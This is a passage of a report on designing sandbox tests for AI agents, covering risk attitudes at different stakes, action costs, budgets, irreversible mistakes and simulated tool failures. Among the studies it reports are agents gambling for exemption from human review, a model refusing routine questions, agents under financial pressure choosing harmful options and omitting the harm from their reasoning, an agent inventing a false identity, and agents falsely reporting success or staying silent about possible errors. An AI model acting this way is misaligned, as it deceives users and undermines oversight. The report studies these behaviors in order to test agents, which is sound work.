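At the top of the range, Sonnet 5 would give up a gamble worth $10 million on average for a sure $7.6 million. The prompt included the gamble's average value, so the model did not have to calculate it.

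Becoming more cautious as the stakes rise isn't necessarily a mistake. Economists often assume that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. If satisfaction grows with the logarithm of wealth, for example, someone with $100,000 would value the $5-or-$15 gamble at almost exactly $10, but the $5 million-or-$15 million gamble at about $8.7 million, a premium of −13%. Opus 5 and Gemini come close to that. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing human caution from their training text, or that later safety training made them more careful when more is at stake. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

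Holt and Laury's participants ignored the size of hypothetical prizes, but those prizes stopped at a few hundred dollars, so the result is weak evidence that models treat stated money as people treat real money. Mikaelson and colleagues also ran gambles in a more comparable range, worth $4 to $200 on average. In these gambles, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro hardly reacted to the amount, much like people answering a hypothetical question. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, became far more cautious as the amounts rose. Its certainty equivalent fell by about a sixth of the distance between the gamble's worst and best outcomes.

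Llama 4 Maverick also grew more cautious between $4 and $200, although in the other test it stayed close to risk-neutral from $10 to $10 million. The other test printed the average value, which may have led a weaker model to the neutral answer. If so, a finding that a model ignores the stakes can depend on how the prompt presents them.

A decision-maker's existing wealth should matter too, but models respond to it erratically. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models how much they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss and doubles with each additional toss. The average prize is infinite, yet people offer only small sums. Most models did too, with a median of $10 in one setting. The researchers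 then limited the game to twenty tosses, which can only make it worse for the player. In the same setting, 26 of the 28 models bid the limited game's average value, $21, so many of them offered more for a worse game. When the prompt changed the player's wealth from $100 to $10,000, the bids often changed weakly or inconsistently. A shrinking account balance in a sandbox may therefore affect a model less than it would a person, unless the balance also limits what the model can buy.

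### Whose tokens, and what they are for

A deployed agent usually acts for someone else, but many test prompts describe the task as a game. Mikaelson and colleagues compared the two situations by asking nine models to choose for themselves and then for a person whose preferences the model had to estimate. In another version, they told the models that each token was worth $10 to that person. The table gives certainty equivalents, in tokens, for a gamble worth 10 tokens on average.

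| Model | For itself | For a person | Change when the person's tokens became money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | +0.39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | no reliable change |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | no reliable change |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | −0.67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | −0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | −0.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | no reliable change |
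| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | −0.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | no reliable change |

Five models (Kimi, Opus, GLM, Gemini and Llama) were reliably more cautious when choosing for a person than when choosing for themselves. They may have been predicting what people would choose rather than taking greater care, since people tend to avoid risk and the prompt asked for the person's preferences. Either way, testing a model with a game it plays for itself can make it look bolder than it would be with a customer's money.

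The researchers also attached consequences to tokens that the model won for itself or for another AI system. In one version, more tokens meant more GPU cores, the processors on which models run. In another, more tokens meant stronger steering of future responses toward helpful behavior. Opus 5's certainty equivalent for its own tokens fell by 0.51 with GPU cores and by 1.06 with steering. Gemini's choices did not change with either consequence, though they had changed with money for a person. GPT-5.6 Sol's choices did not change with any of the consequences.

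Across all nine models, the researchers could make 42 valid comparisons between tokens with and without a consequence. Twenty showed a statistically reliable change, 18 of them toward caution. Most of the changes were smaller than one token, which is the gap between neighboring sure payments, so they may come from different answers at a single payment. Nobody delivered any cores, steering or cash, and the researchers did not try to convince the models that anyone would.

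### Stakes with a story around them

Realistic stories had larger effects, at least on one model. Mikaelson and colleagues wrote vignettes in which a decision-maker chose between a sure outcome and a 50/50 gamble. In one, the manager of a teachers' pension fund could choose a guaranteed annual return or invest in a fund that would return either 12% or 2%. Others concerned crops, medical treatment, school curricula, or an AI system's own energy supply and number of users.

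Most models stayed close to risk-neutral in nearly all of the vignettes. Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six, meaning it gave up more than 20% of the average value to avoid the gamble. The paper's text puts the total number of vignettes at 14, but a figure caption and the appendix put it at 13. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly cautious only about the pension fund. In their written explanations, both cited the harm a poor decade would do to retired teachers.

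The largest effect came from a vignette about autonomy. An AI system could have a fixed share of its decisions exempted from human review, or take a gamble that would exempt either 80 or 10 of every 100 decisions, 45 on average. In one run, Opus 5 chose a guaranteed 14 over the gamble and wrote that oversight catches errors the model cannot detect itself. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol calculated the average and gambled even when the guaranteed share was 34. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations may not describe what produced the choices. But the choices alone show that Opus 5's fairly mild caution over abstract tokens was a poor predictor of its behavior in this vignette.

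Rewording the prompts also changed the model's answers less when the consequences were definite. In three vignettes, a low result triggered a stated event, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank, and rewording moved the certainty equivalent by 0.01 to 0.06 of the tested range. In three others, the low result was a smaller quantity, such as less revenue or fewer trips, and rewording moved the certainty equivalent by 0.15 to 0.24. The researchers tentatively suggest that a stated event gives the model one obvious rule to follow, whereas with a bare quantity it must decide each time whether to be cautious.

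Newer models tend to engage less with the scenario. Among answers that chose the option with the higher average, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The later Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to answer instead. It refused every question about its own tokens, even when the tokens had no stated use, and 69% of questions about a person's tokens. On the autonomy vignette, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. Because these refusals depend so heavily on the order of the options, they are probably reactions to the wording rather than the stakes.

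### The same game in larger numbers

Larger sums of money can reasonably change what a person does. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, used a change that, according to standard theory, should have no effect at all. They had models play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do best together if both cooperate, but each does better individually by defecting. The prompt described a criminal interrogation and told each player to keep its total penalty low:

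| | Other player defects | Other player cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| You defect | 6 | 0 |
| You cooperate | 10 | 2 |

The numbers are your own penalties. The researchers multiplied them all by a factor λ, which took ten values from 0.01 to 1,000. The penalties were 0, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.1 at the smallest λ, and 0, 2,000, 6,000 and 10,000 at the largest.

Multiplying every penalty by the same positive factor λ shouldn't change a player's choice. Suppose a player thinks the other will defect with probability p. The expected penalty is 6p for defecting and 10p + 2(1 − p) for cooperating. Scaling multiplies both by λ, so whichever was smaller stays smaller. The same holds over repeated rounds, because the total penalty of every possible plan is multiplied by the same factor.

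This argument assumes that the player cares only about the printed penalties. Multiplying a cash prize by 1,000 is different because the thousandth dollar may matter less to a person than the first. A larger prize can also outweigh boredom or concerns about fairness, as Smith's dominance condition requires. Similarly, in the models' game, the story of the interrogation stayed the same while the penalties grew.

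Han and colleagues tested five models, each against a copy of itself, in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. They used a line in the prompt to tell each player that it was cooperative or selfish, which gave four pairings. They repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 10,000 ten-round games. The table shows each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten scales.

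| Model | Lowest | Highest | As the penalties grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | rose sharply |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | rose, then leveled off |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | stayed high throughout |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | fell slightly |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | dipped, then recovered |

Chance doesn't explain these gaps. When the researchers shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times, gaps as large as the real ones rarely or never appeared for any model. Averaging the five models would have hidden much of the effect, because their cooperation rates often moved in opposite directions. The combined rate varied by only 15 percentage points, compared with 64 for Grok alone.

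The scale of the penalties also changed how instructions affected cooperation. When no printed penalty exceeded 1, Gemini cooperated 46 points less often after being told that it was cooperative than after being told that it was selfish. At larger scales, it cooperated 22 points more often after the cooperative instruction than after the selfish one. Claude showed the same reversal, from 22 points less to 21 points more. Qwen and Grok cooperated more under the selfish instruction at every scale.

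These effects don't look like human reactions to stakes. In the human experiments that Han and colleagues survey, larger sums barely change contributions to a public good, but they make people slightly less generous when dividing money with a stranger and make recipients less likely to reject a poor offer. The effects on people are usually modest, tend to go in the same direction in a given game, and appear when the stakes are large compared with people's incomes. Much of the change in the models came at or below the original scale, where a person would hardly notice a difference in stakes.

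One explanation is that models process fractions differently from whole numbers, since small decimals are rare in text about rewards. Formatting alone doesn't account for the results. In a check on Gemini, adding a third decimal place changed cooperation by about one percentage point, while raising λ from 0.1 to 1 changed it by almost ten. Another possibility is that larger numbers draw a model's attention away from the story and the personality line. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

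The scale effect also varied by a factor of about two across languages within each model, but this difference is harder to interpret because the Chinese and Arabic prompts listed penalties while telling the player to maximize a reward. All five models were small, fast or run without extended reasoning, so a stronger model might treat the rescaled game as the same one. Still, the result suggests that in a sandbox with its own currency, pricing a chair at 0.15 credits rather than 150 could affect how the agent negotiates for it.

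### Taking the payment away

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, tested the effect of removing the payment from the prompt. Their four models, including GPT-4o, made 25 decisions about how to divide 100 points between two assets, only one of which would pay out. The normal prompt stated that one decision, picked at random, would determine the model's payoff. In a similar task, the models divided points between themselves and a stranger.

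The researchers scored the decisions for consistency. A score of 1 means that some stable set of preferences could explain all 25 choices, and 0.80 means roughly that contradictory choices wasted up to a fifth of the budget. Removing the payment made no substantial difference. The one significant change they report was a drop of 0.004 for GPT-4o in the investment task. Multiplying the returns by 1,000, however, lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, from 0.980 to 0.802 in the investment task and from 0.994 to 0.935 in the sharing task.

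This is weak evidence that payment doesn't matter. A model could go from very cautious to consistently reckless and still score 1. In the investment task, the prompt without payment also told the model to choose what it liked most instead of maximizing the payoff. The sharing task is a better comparison because both versions asked for what the model liked most.

Wang and colleagues suspect that removing a payment rule changes little, because models may have no wants of their own that a payment could satisfy. They still recommend stating one, mainly so that results can be compared with human experiments.

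### What a small-stakes test can predict

None of these experiments gave a model anything or took anything away. The researchers changed words and numbers in a prompt, so they could not measure hypothetical bias the way Holt and Laury did, by offering the same choice with and without a real payoff. Mikaelson and colleagues say they don't know whether any model treated its decisions as having real consequences.

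Some results can therefore be read in more than one way. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answers whether tokens were worthless or worth $10 each to a person. It may have registered the stakes without treating them as relevant to a sensible choice, or it may have treated the whole exercise as arithmetic. Opus 5's caution could reflect concern about the outcome or be a good imitation of how a careful adviser would answer. Results are even harder to interpret when a model doubts that its environment is real.

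There is much better evidence on the narrower question of whether behavior at small stakes predicts behavior at large ones. For several current models it does not, even when both stakes are only described in text. A company that tested Sonnet 5 on $10 gambles would expect it to give up a $10 million gamble for about $9 million, but that estimate would be off by about $1.4 million. GPT-5.6 Sol appears perfectly risk-neutral with tokens and at $10, but not at $10 million. A deployed agent also gets its information about the stakes only from text, so the same shift could appear in deployment, whether or not the model has any concept of real money.

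How large it would be is uncertain, because buying office chairs or managing a fund is not like answering a lottery question with printed odds. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers to lottery questions may not predict what agents do. Ge and colleagues found that replacing printed odds with a list of past results, which is closer to what an agent at work usually has, changed the choices of conversational models dramatically and those of reasoning models moderately.

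Testers can avoid extrapolating from small stakes to large ones by simulating the stakes an agent will face in use. Holt and Laury needed real cash to raise the stakes for people, but a sandbox can show an agent a $10 million account for free. If a company plans to let an agent spend $6,000 on chairs, it can test the agent with a budget of $6,000, stated in dollars, name the customer it is buying for, and describe the consequences of a bad purchase. Testing with 6 tokens saves no money and may measure a different attitude to risk.

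## Charging agents for actions, retries and mistakes

A sandbox can give an agent a $6,000 budget for chairs but charge nothing for searches, clicks and retries. In deployment, every step costs at least the fee for running the model, and some steps do damage. Testers can account for both in three ways. They can deduct charges from the score after the run, show the agent a price for each action, or give the agent a budget for its actions and stop the run when it is spent. These methods correct different errors, as a small example shows.

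### A $10 task with a 30% chance of success

Suppose a task is worth $10, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3, and the agent can tell when it has succeeded. If the agent can make up to ten free attempts, it fails the task only when all ten fail. The chance of that is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so the agent succeeds about 97% of the time.

If each attempt costs $2 and has a 30% chance of earning $10, the agent gains $1 per attempt on average. If each attempt costs $4, it loses $1 on average. If the cost stays at $2 but each attempt also has a 10% chance of causing $50 of permanent damage, the expected damage is $5. The agent then loses $4 per attempt on average and should decline the task.

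For an agent that stops at its first success or after k attempts, the expected result of the whole run is

E = (pV − c − qD) × (1 − (1 − p)^k) / p

Here p is the chance of success, V the value of the task, c the price of an attempt, q the chance of damage and D its cost. The part after the multiplication sign is the average number of attempts, which is 3.24 when the limit is ten. Because it is always positive, allowing more attempts can't turn an expected loss into a gain and only makes the loss larger. On average, a run gains $3.24 at $2 an attempt, loses $3.24 at $4, and loses $12.96 at $2 with the risk of damage. The success rate is 97% in all three cases, but in the last one about 27% of runs cause damage at least once.

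Deducting costs afterwards corrects a scoring error, as with the delivery fee on the chairs. This is enough when the deployed agent won't see the costs either, which is common because the company gets the bill for the model. But an agent that knew about the $4 price might have declined the task and finished at zero.

Showing the price during the test corrects that behavior shift if the agent also has a reason to limit spending, such as an instruction to spend as little as possible. A budget corrects a feasibility error by limiting how many attempts the agent can make. With $6 to spend at $2 a try, the agent gets three attempts, and its success rate falls from 97% to 66% even if it ignores cost. If it can see the balance, the budget may also change its choices.

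### What pass@k and pass^k assume

Two common measures build an assumption about retries into the score. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (pass@10) and a 0.0006% chance of succeeding in all ten (pass^10). For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, these figures are nearly 100% and 35%.

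Pass@k does not penalize failed attempts. It also assumes that someone can pick out the good attempt and that each attempt starts from a clean state. This suits a programmer who has reliable tests and can throw away nine bad drafts. It works less well for research questions, because it gives credit if any of the ten answers is correct, even if nobody could have told which one.

Pass^k treats every failure as final. This suits an airline's service agent that handles ten similar requests from ten customers, since refunding one customer doesn't make up for wrongly cancelling another's booking. But it counts harmless and disastrous failures the same, and gives no credit to an agent that could easily notice and repair its mistakes.

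Buying chairs is between these cases. The agent can repeat a failed search with little consequence, but a failed purchase may leave an order behind, so the next attempt starts from a worse position.

The two measures can also agree. If an agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, both are 50% for any k. A wide gap between them means that the agent's results vary from run to run on the same task, which is when the price of a retry matters most.

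### Costs deducted after the run

*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) was an early argument that agent evaluations should control for cost. It ran each agent five times on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and plotted accuracy against the fees for calling the models. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea on a much larger scale, with 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000.

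The Pareto frontier for each benchmark is the line of agents that offer the best accuracy for their cost, including what a buyer could get by splitting tasks between two agents. If one agent scores 40% for $1 a task and another scores 60% for $5, a company that sends half its tasks to each averages 50% for $3, so an agent that scores 45% for $3 isn't worth buying.

The most expensive run was on the cost-accuracy frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. On a test of web navigation, one combination of model and software cost $1,577 and another $171, though their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. With more reasoning, accuracy stayed the same or fell in 21 of 36 comparisons.

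These models date from 2025, and prices have changed too. The price of OpenAI's o3 had already dropped by 80% since its release. A deduction is still easy to update, because the logs record how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) each run used, and anyone can multiply those counts by new prices. The choice of unit also affects the results. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks when the researchers counted tokens, but for only one when they counted dollars.

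Cost data can be less reliable than they look. Srinivasan (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, reanalyzed 58,197 records from the same leaderboard, covering seven benchmarks. Reported costs differed from standardized token-based estimates by a factor of up to 11.7. The data were also too thin to confirm a difference in accuracy for 27 of the 35 steps along the cost-accuracy frontiers, where each step goes from a cheaper agent to a more expensive one that seems more accurate.

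Srinivasan reduced the cost of testing agents by using successive halving, in which a tester tries every agent on a few tasks, drops the weaker ones, and spends the rest of the money on the remaining agents. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, this method met the study's target for choosing a good agent at 6.6% of the cost of testing everything. The calculation assumes that the tester knows each task's cost in advance.

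### Prices the agent can see

*CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives agents travel-planning tasks, a full list of tool prices, and instructions to reach the goal as cheaply as possible. Each task has a fixed series of steps. A basic tool performs one step and costs between 15 and 25 units. A combined tool performs several consecutive steps and costs the sum of their basic prices, plus or minus a random amount. For example, two steps might cost 18 and 21 units separately but 36 together.

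Most models completed the task but missed the cheapest path. GPT-4o reached the right answer in 90.3% of five-step tasks but took the cheapest path in only 13.7%. A simple rule that chose the tool with the lowest average cost at each step produced the cheapest path in 10.8%. The table shows results for models tested at two task lengths.

| Model | Right answer, five steps | Cheapest path, five steps | Cheapest path, eight steps |
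|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 95.5% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.5% | 83.7% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.6% | 33.6% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.9% | 17.3% | 5.3% |

A test that recorded only right answers would have shown the first three models as nearly equal. Longer tasks are harder partly because the number of possible routes grows rapidly with the number of steps. If every series of consecutive steps short of the whole task has a combined tool, a five-step task has 15 routes and an eight-step task has 127. Models that listed more of the possible routes before choosing also did better.

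In a further test, prices changed mid-task without notice. GPT-5's rate fell by around 20 points, and to 34.9% in the hardest version. Withdrawing a tool changed the best route more than a price change did, but reduced the models' performance less. Agents received a notice when a tool became unavailable but had to detect price changes themselves.

These figures probably overstate how much money the models would waste, because a path counts as a failure even if it costs only one unit more than the cheapest. Models did better when the researchers widened the price differences, which suggests that many of their mistakes added little to the total cost. All ten models are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

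In *CostBench*, the agent knows what every tool will do. More often, an agent must decide whether to accept a penalty to get information of uncertain value, such as a second look at a seller's reviews. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) reduces this problem to a game with three boxes, one of which holds a prize worth 1. The agent can check a box, which multiplies its eventual reward by a discount factor γ, or name a box and finish. The best strategy is to name the most likely box if its probability is above γ, and otherwise to check it.

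Suppose the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If γ is 0.5, naming the first box at once is worth 0.6 on average and checking it first is worth only 0.45, so the agent should name it at once. If γ is 0.8, checking first is worth about 0.74, so the agent should check.

Qwen3-8B followed the best rule in 23% of games when the prompt left out the probabilities and in 94% when it included them. The low figure is expected because applying the rule requires knowing the probabilities. Even with the probabilities, the model followed the rule in only 20% of games when it could not reason before answering. Displaying a price did little unless the agent also had an estimate of the probabilities and could reason about them.

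On 1,000 factual questions, the same model could answer from memory or look for evidence and receive a discounted reward. With reasoning off, it almost always looked, answered 61.9% correctly and earned an average reward of 0.244. With reasoning on, it looked 61.4% of the time and answered only 50.1% correctly, but earned 0.283. A leaderboard that ignored the discount would wrongly rank the version without reasoning higher.

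Training an agent with penalties for its actions doesn't guarantee that it responds to them. In another task, the model had to read a data file of unknown format. It could run small tests of the format first or run its code immediately, and each action reduced the reward. Ding and colleagues trained it by trial and error on the reduced reward, which rose from 0.229 to 0.259. But the trained model always tested before running code, regardless of which reduced the reward more. When they also supplied estimates of the likely format, training produced a model that adjusted to the penalties and achieved a reward of 0.268.

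The gain in reward was small, but the difference in behavior matters for testing. An agent with a fixed habit looks sensible at any price that suits the habit. A tester has to run the same task at two or more prices to tell whether the agent is responding to the price.

### Budgets that run out

A limit on spending or on the number of actions doesn't depend on the agent's judgment, but it may have no effect if it is too generous. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) limited how often a research agent could search the web and open pages. They tested the agent on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that take persistent searching. In some runs, the agent could see a running count of what it had used and what remained. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with costs that include model tokens and tool fees.

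| Limit for each tool | Agent sees the count | Correct answers | Searches per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | no | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2¢ |
| 30 | no | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0¢ |
| 100 | no | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9¢ |
| 10 | yes | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8¢ |

Raising the limit from 30 to 100 barely changed how much the agent searched, because it usually stopped on its own after about 14 searches. Fewer than 1% of questions needed more than 50 tool calls, so a limit of 100 hardly constrained this agent.

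With a limit of 10, the agent that saw the count did as well as one that had ten times the allowance and no count. It did this by using slightly more of its allowance than the agent without a count and opening nearly twice as many pages. So besides making the agent use its allowance sparingly, the count let it see that it had enough left to keep looking.

However, the improvement can't be attributed to the count alone, because the same addition to the prompt also advised the agent on how to use its tools at different budget levels and told it to make the best use of what it had. The improvement was also modest. At a limit of 100, accuracy rose from 12.6% to 14.6%, with an uncertainty of about 1.2 points on each figure.

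Agents can also treat a spending limit as permission to spend. *ScamWorld* (2026) tested web agents on fraudulent sites. Agents that voiced a concern but were still deceived usually cited the user's request as justification, and some read a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees. For example, an agent with $6,000 for chairs might accept a surprise fee of $400 because the total is still under the limit. After raising a concern, agents went ahead in 328 of 1,433 cases that involved a payment, but in only 3 of 360 that involved passwords, card details or access to a wallet. Stating an explicit budget had no clear association with whether they went ahead.

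### Mistakes that a reset erases

Prices and budgets usually apply to actions, regardless of their results. Mistakes need separate treatment because some do much more harm than others. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues note that web benchmarks give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card number. When the researchers searched their logs, they found agents that had booked flights with the wrong card.

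*Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace, fines agents that trade without the required approvals. MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 violations and $51,750 in fines, or about $2,300 per violation, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 had no penalized violations. The fines make the score reflect violations, but it is unclear whether they also deter them without a version of the marketplace that has no fines for comparison. MiniMax M2.5 evidently learned little from the fines, since it kept breaking the rules.

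An agent can keep working after a fine, but some mistakes prevent it from completing later tasks. For example, an agent might work through twenty purchasing tasks with a shared list of suppliers, and have a 5% chance of deleting the list in each task. If the tester restores the list every time, as in an ordinary test, the agent fails only the tasks in which it deletes the list, and completes 95% on average. If the tester never restores the list and the agent can't work without it, the same agent also fails every task after the deletion, and completes an average of 12.2 tasks, or 61%.

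A reset also restores more than anyone could restore in deployment. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes what an agent has read and concluded from what it has changed in the world. A developer can always cut the agent's context back to an earlier point, but can only partly undo its effects on the world. The paper calls an action irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if the compensation would cost too much. By this definition, a purchase with a small restocking fee is reversible, while one that would take a lawsuit to cancel is irreversible.

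Whether an action can be undone can depend on circumstances, even for a single tool. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools into five classes of reversibility, with rules that depend on how an agent uses each tool. In experiments with files, databases and web browsers, they found that recovery depended on whether someone had saved the earlier state and on what had changed since. If a sandbox keeps a snapshot that the real system lacks, an agent that relies on undoing its mistakes will pass the test but fail in use, which is another feasibility error.

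Labels supplied with the tools are a weak substitute for this kind of check. They differed from Waghmare and Sufi's draft ratings for 118 of 481 comparable tools, though the draft ratings are also uncertain. The researchers also applied a guard to 2,158 recorded runs, requiring approval before actions that are hard to undo. It would have stopped the harmful action in all 29 runs where they could trace an attack's success to a particular action. A simpler rule, based on whether a tool only reads data or also changes it, would have stopped 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the guard added only nine requests for approval.

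It is harder to establish whether agents themselves become more careful when they can't undo an action. No published study seems to have given the same agent the same task and tool with and without a working way to undo the result. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) comes closest. It examines agents whose tools return incomplete results, so that a request to cancel something might fit more than one record. The researchers repeated three of their tests with 13 agents after replacing the irreversible verb with a reversible one. Four of the agents then acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often in one test, and three did so 29 to 38 points more often in another.

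Some agents seem to take more risks when an action sounds reversible. The evidence is limited because changing the verb may also make the action sound less serious, and because no agent faced the consequences of its choice. If the effect is real, how it changes behavior in a sandbox depends on what the agent notices. An agent that treats the sandbox as resettable might be more reckless there than in deployment, while one that notices only an irreversible-sounding verb might be equally careful in both.

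The study also found a weakness in relying on undo. In one test with the reversible verb, 12 agents acted despite the incomplete results, and 11 of them told the user about the problem in at most half of those runs. A user who doesn't know that the agent may have changed the wrong record has no reason to undo the change.

### When the money runs low

A budget may also affect how far an agent will go to protect it. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026), a NeurIPS position paper, studied agents whose simulated businesses were losing money. In the first phase, ordinary coordination failures between supply-chain agents often bankrupted businesses. The paper then examined which tools agents used to recover their losses, and finally whether browser agents would complete purchases at a simulated checkout that obscured the illegal context.

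The researchers found that financial pressure can change which tools agents choose and how often they use them, and that the options available for relieving that pressure were often harmful. In December 2026 they repeated the experiments with 16 newer models, two of them modified to remove their tendency to refuse. Because the researchers chose which tools were available, the experiments are better evidence of what agents may do when they have a harmful option than of how often such options would arise in real businesses.

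The effect of pressure varies across other experiments. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten models chose memes to post, with and without a prompt that put their economic survival at risk. Under pressure, every model chose the most harmful option more often, by 14.8 percentage points on average. Leading models also became less likely to mention the harm in their reasoning.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found no such effect among agents that traded with one another. Agents whose revenue had been falling over three days had 0.85 times the other agents' odds of sending misleading or otherwise misaligned messages. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.28 to 2.45, so the data are compatible with anything from a large reduction in the odds to more than a doubling.

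The studies' designs may explain part of the disagreement. *MemeEconomy* compared the same choices with and without pressure in the prompt, while the trading study compared agents whose revenue happened to rise or fall. An explicit threat could influence a model more than falling revenue does, but only an experiment that varied the two separately could test this.

In *Asking agents to make money to survive*, Chopra told two agents to earn money by any means necessary and warned them that they would "die" if they ran out of tokens. One started with 10,000 tokens and the other with 1 million, and a language model simulated the internet for both. The agent with the small budget grouped its actions to save tokens, gave up on plans that would use too many, and kept reminding itself to stay within the law. The agent with the large budget explored widely and invented a name, birth date and address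 when a site asked for its real identity.

Here the agent with the smaller budget behaved more scrupulously, but each agent was run only once, and both suspected they were in a simulation. The shared prompt also mentioned a budget of 1 million tokens, which contradicted the smaller figure. Chopra calls the runs exploratory. A cleaner test would keep the budget fixed and change only the threat that the agent will die when the money is gone, since a company that limits an agent's spending on chairs has no reason to make that threat.

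## Simulated tools, clocks and users

A tester can add a price or a fine to a sandbox by setting a number. Slow services, lost replies and impatient customers take more work to simulate, because a program has to imitate their behavior. Many mock tools leave all of this out and answer every call immediately, correctly and in full.

### One order on a mock and on a live service

Suppose an agent calls a tool to order forty office chairs. A simple mock of the tool checks that the call has the right fields, records the order and returns a confirmation number. A live shop's software does the same, but more can go wrong.

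| Stage | Simple mock | Live service |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Accepts any credentials | Rejects a login that expired while the agent compared chairs |
| Rate limit | None | Refuses calls for a minute because the agent searched too quickly |
| Delay | Replies at once | Replies after forty seconds, or never |
| Reply | Complete | May lack the delivery date or break off halfway |
| Error | Names the faulty field | May report only that the server failed |
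| Retry | Replaces the failed call | May create a second order |

Zhou and colleagues matched the failures in their benchmark to bug reports from real agent software. In one, the popular framework LangChain set no time limit on calls by default, so an agent could wait indefinitely for a slow tool. In another, a call without login details failed silently. In a third, a program for running models returned garbled output and the tool call disappeared.

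Failures like these can break a strategy that works on the mock. Suppose the agent resends the order whenever no confirmation arrives. On the mock, a missing confirmation always means that no order exists, so resending it is safe. A live shop may record the order and then lose the connection before the agent gets its reply. The agent orders again, and the company receives eighty chairs. A mock can hide this feasibility error even if it simulates some failures, as long as they all happen before the order takes effect.

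If the reply to an order request is lost, a careful agent would look up its existing orders before trying again. It could also attach the same idempotency key, a unique code that identifies the request, to both calls, so that a service that supports such keys returns the result of the first order instead of creating another. On a mock that never loses a reply, an agent that takes these precautions gets the same score as one that doesn't.

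Testing on the live service might not distinguish them either. If the service loses one reply in 500, a test of 100 orders has an 82% chance of containing no lost replies. An agent that places 5,000 orders a year would face about ten lost replies.

### Making calls fail on purpose

Testers can avoid waiting for rare failures by using fault injection, which means making calls fail on purpose, usually at a set rate. Even a low rate matters in a long task. If a task takes 20 calls and each fails 2% of the time, an agent that cannot recover finishes 0.98²⁰ of its runs, or 67%. An agent that sometimes recovers finishes a share of

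(1 − f(1 − r))ⁿ

where f is the failure rate, r the chance of recovering from a failure, and n the number of calls. With r at one half, the agent finishes 82% of its runs, and with r at 90%, it finishes 96%. On a mock that never fails, all three agents would finish every run.

This formula assumes that failures are independent, but real failures often come in clusters. Suppose instead that the service is down throughout 2% of runs and works perfectly in the rest. Each call still fails 2% of the time on average, but an agent that cannot recover from a failure now finishes 98% of its runs. In the other 2%, retrying immediately doesn't help because the service is still down.

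Besides a failure rate, a tester therefore has to choose how long a fault lasts, which calls it affects, what message the agent receives, and whether the action takes effect before the error. Only a test that includes errors after the action takes effect will catch the duplicate chair order.

Recovery from errors is also worth measuring separately from success. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) measured recovery by injecting errors into tasks with simulated tools. Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, recovered from 24% of failures. It recovered from 90% after the researchers trained it on examples of failures and repairs and let it consult a list of about 55 common errors and their remedies. With the training alone, it recovered from 61%.

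The untrained model also falsely reported success after 71% of failures, compared with 17% for the trained one. For a company waiting for chairs, a false confirmation may be worse than an error message, because nobody knows to order again. Recovery lengthened the average task from about 2.1 steps to 3.2. The size of the improvement is uncertain because GPT-5 simulated the tools, wrote the repairs used in training and graded the results. The trained model may partly have learned to produce recoveries that GPT-5 rates highly.

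### Does cost information really hurt most?

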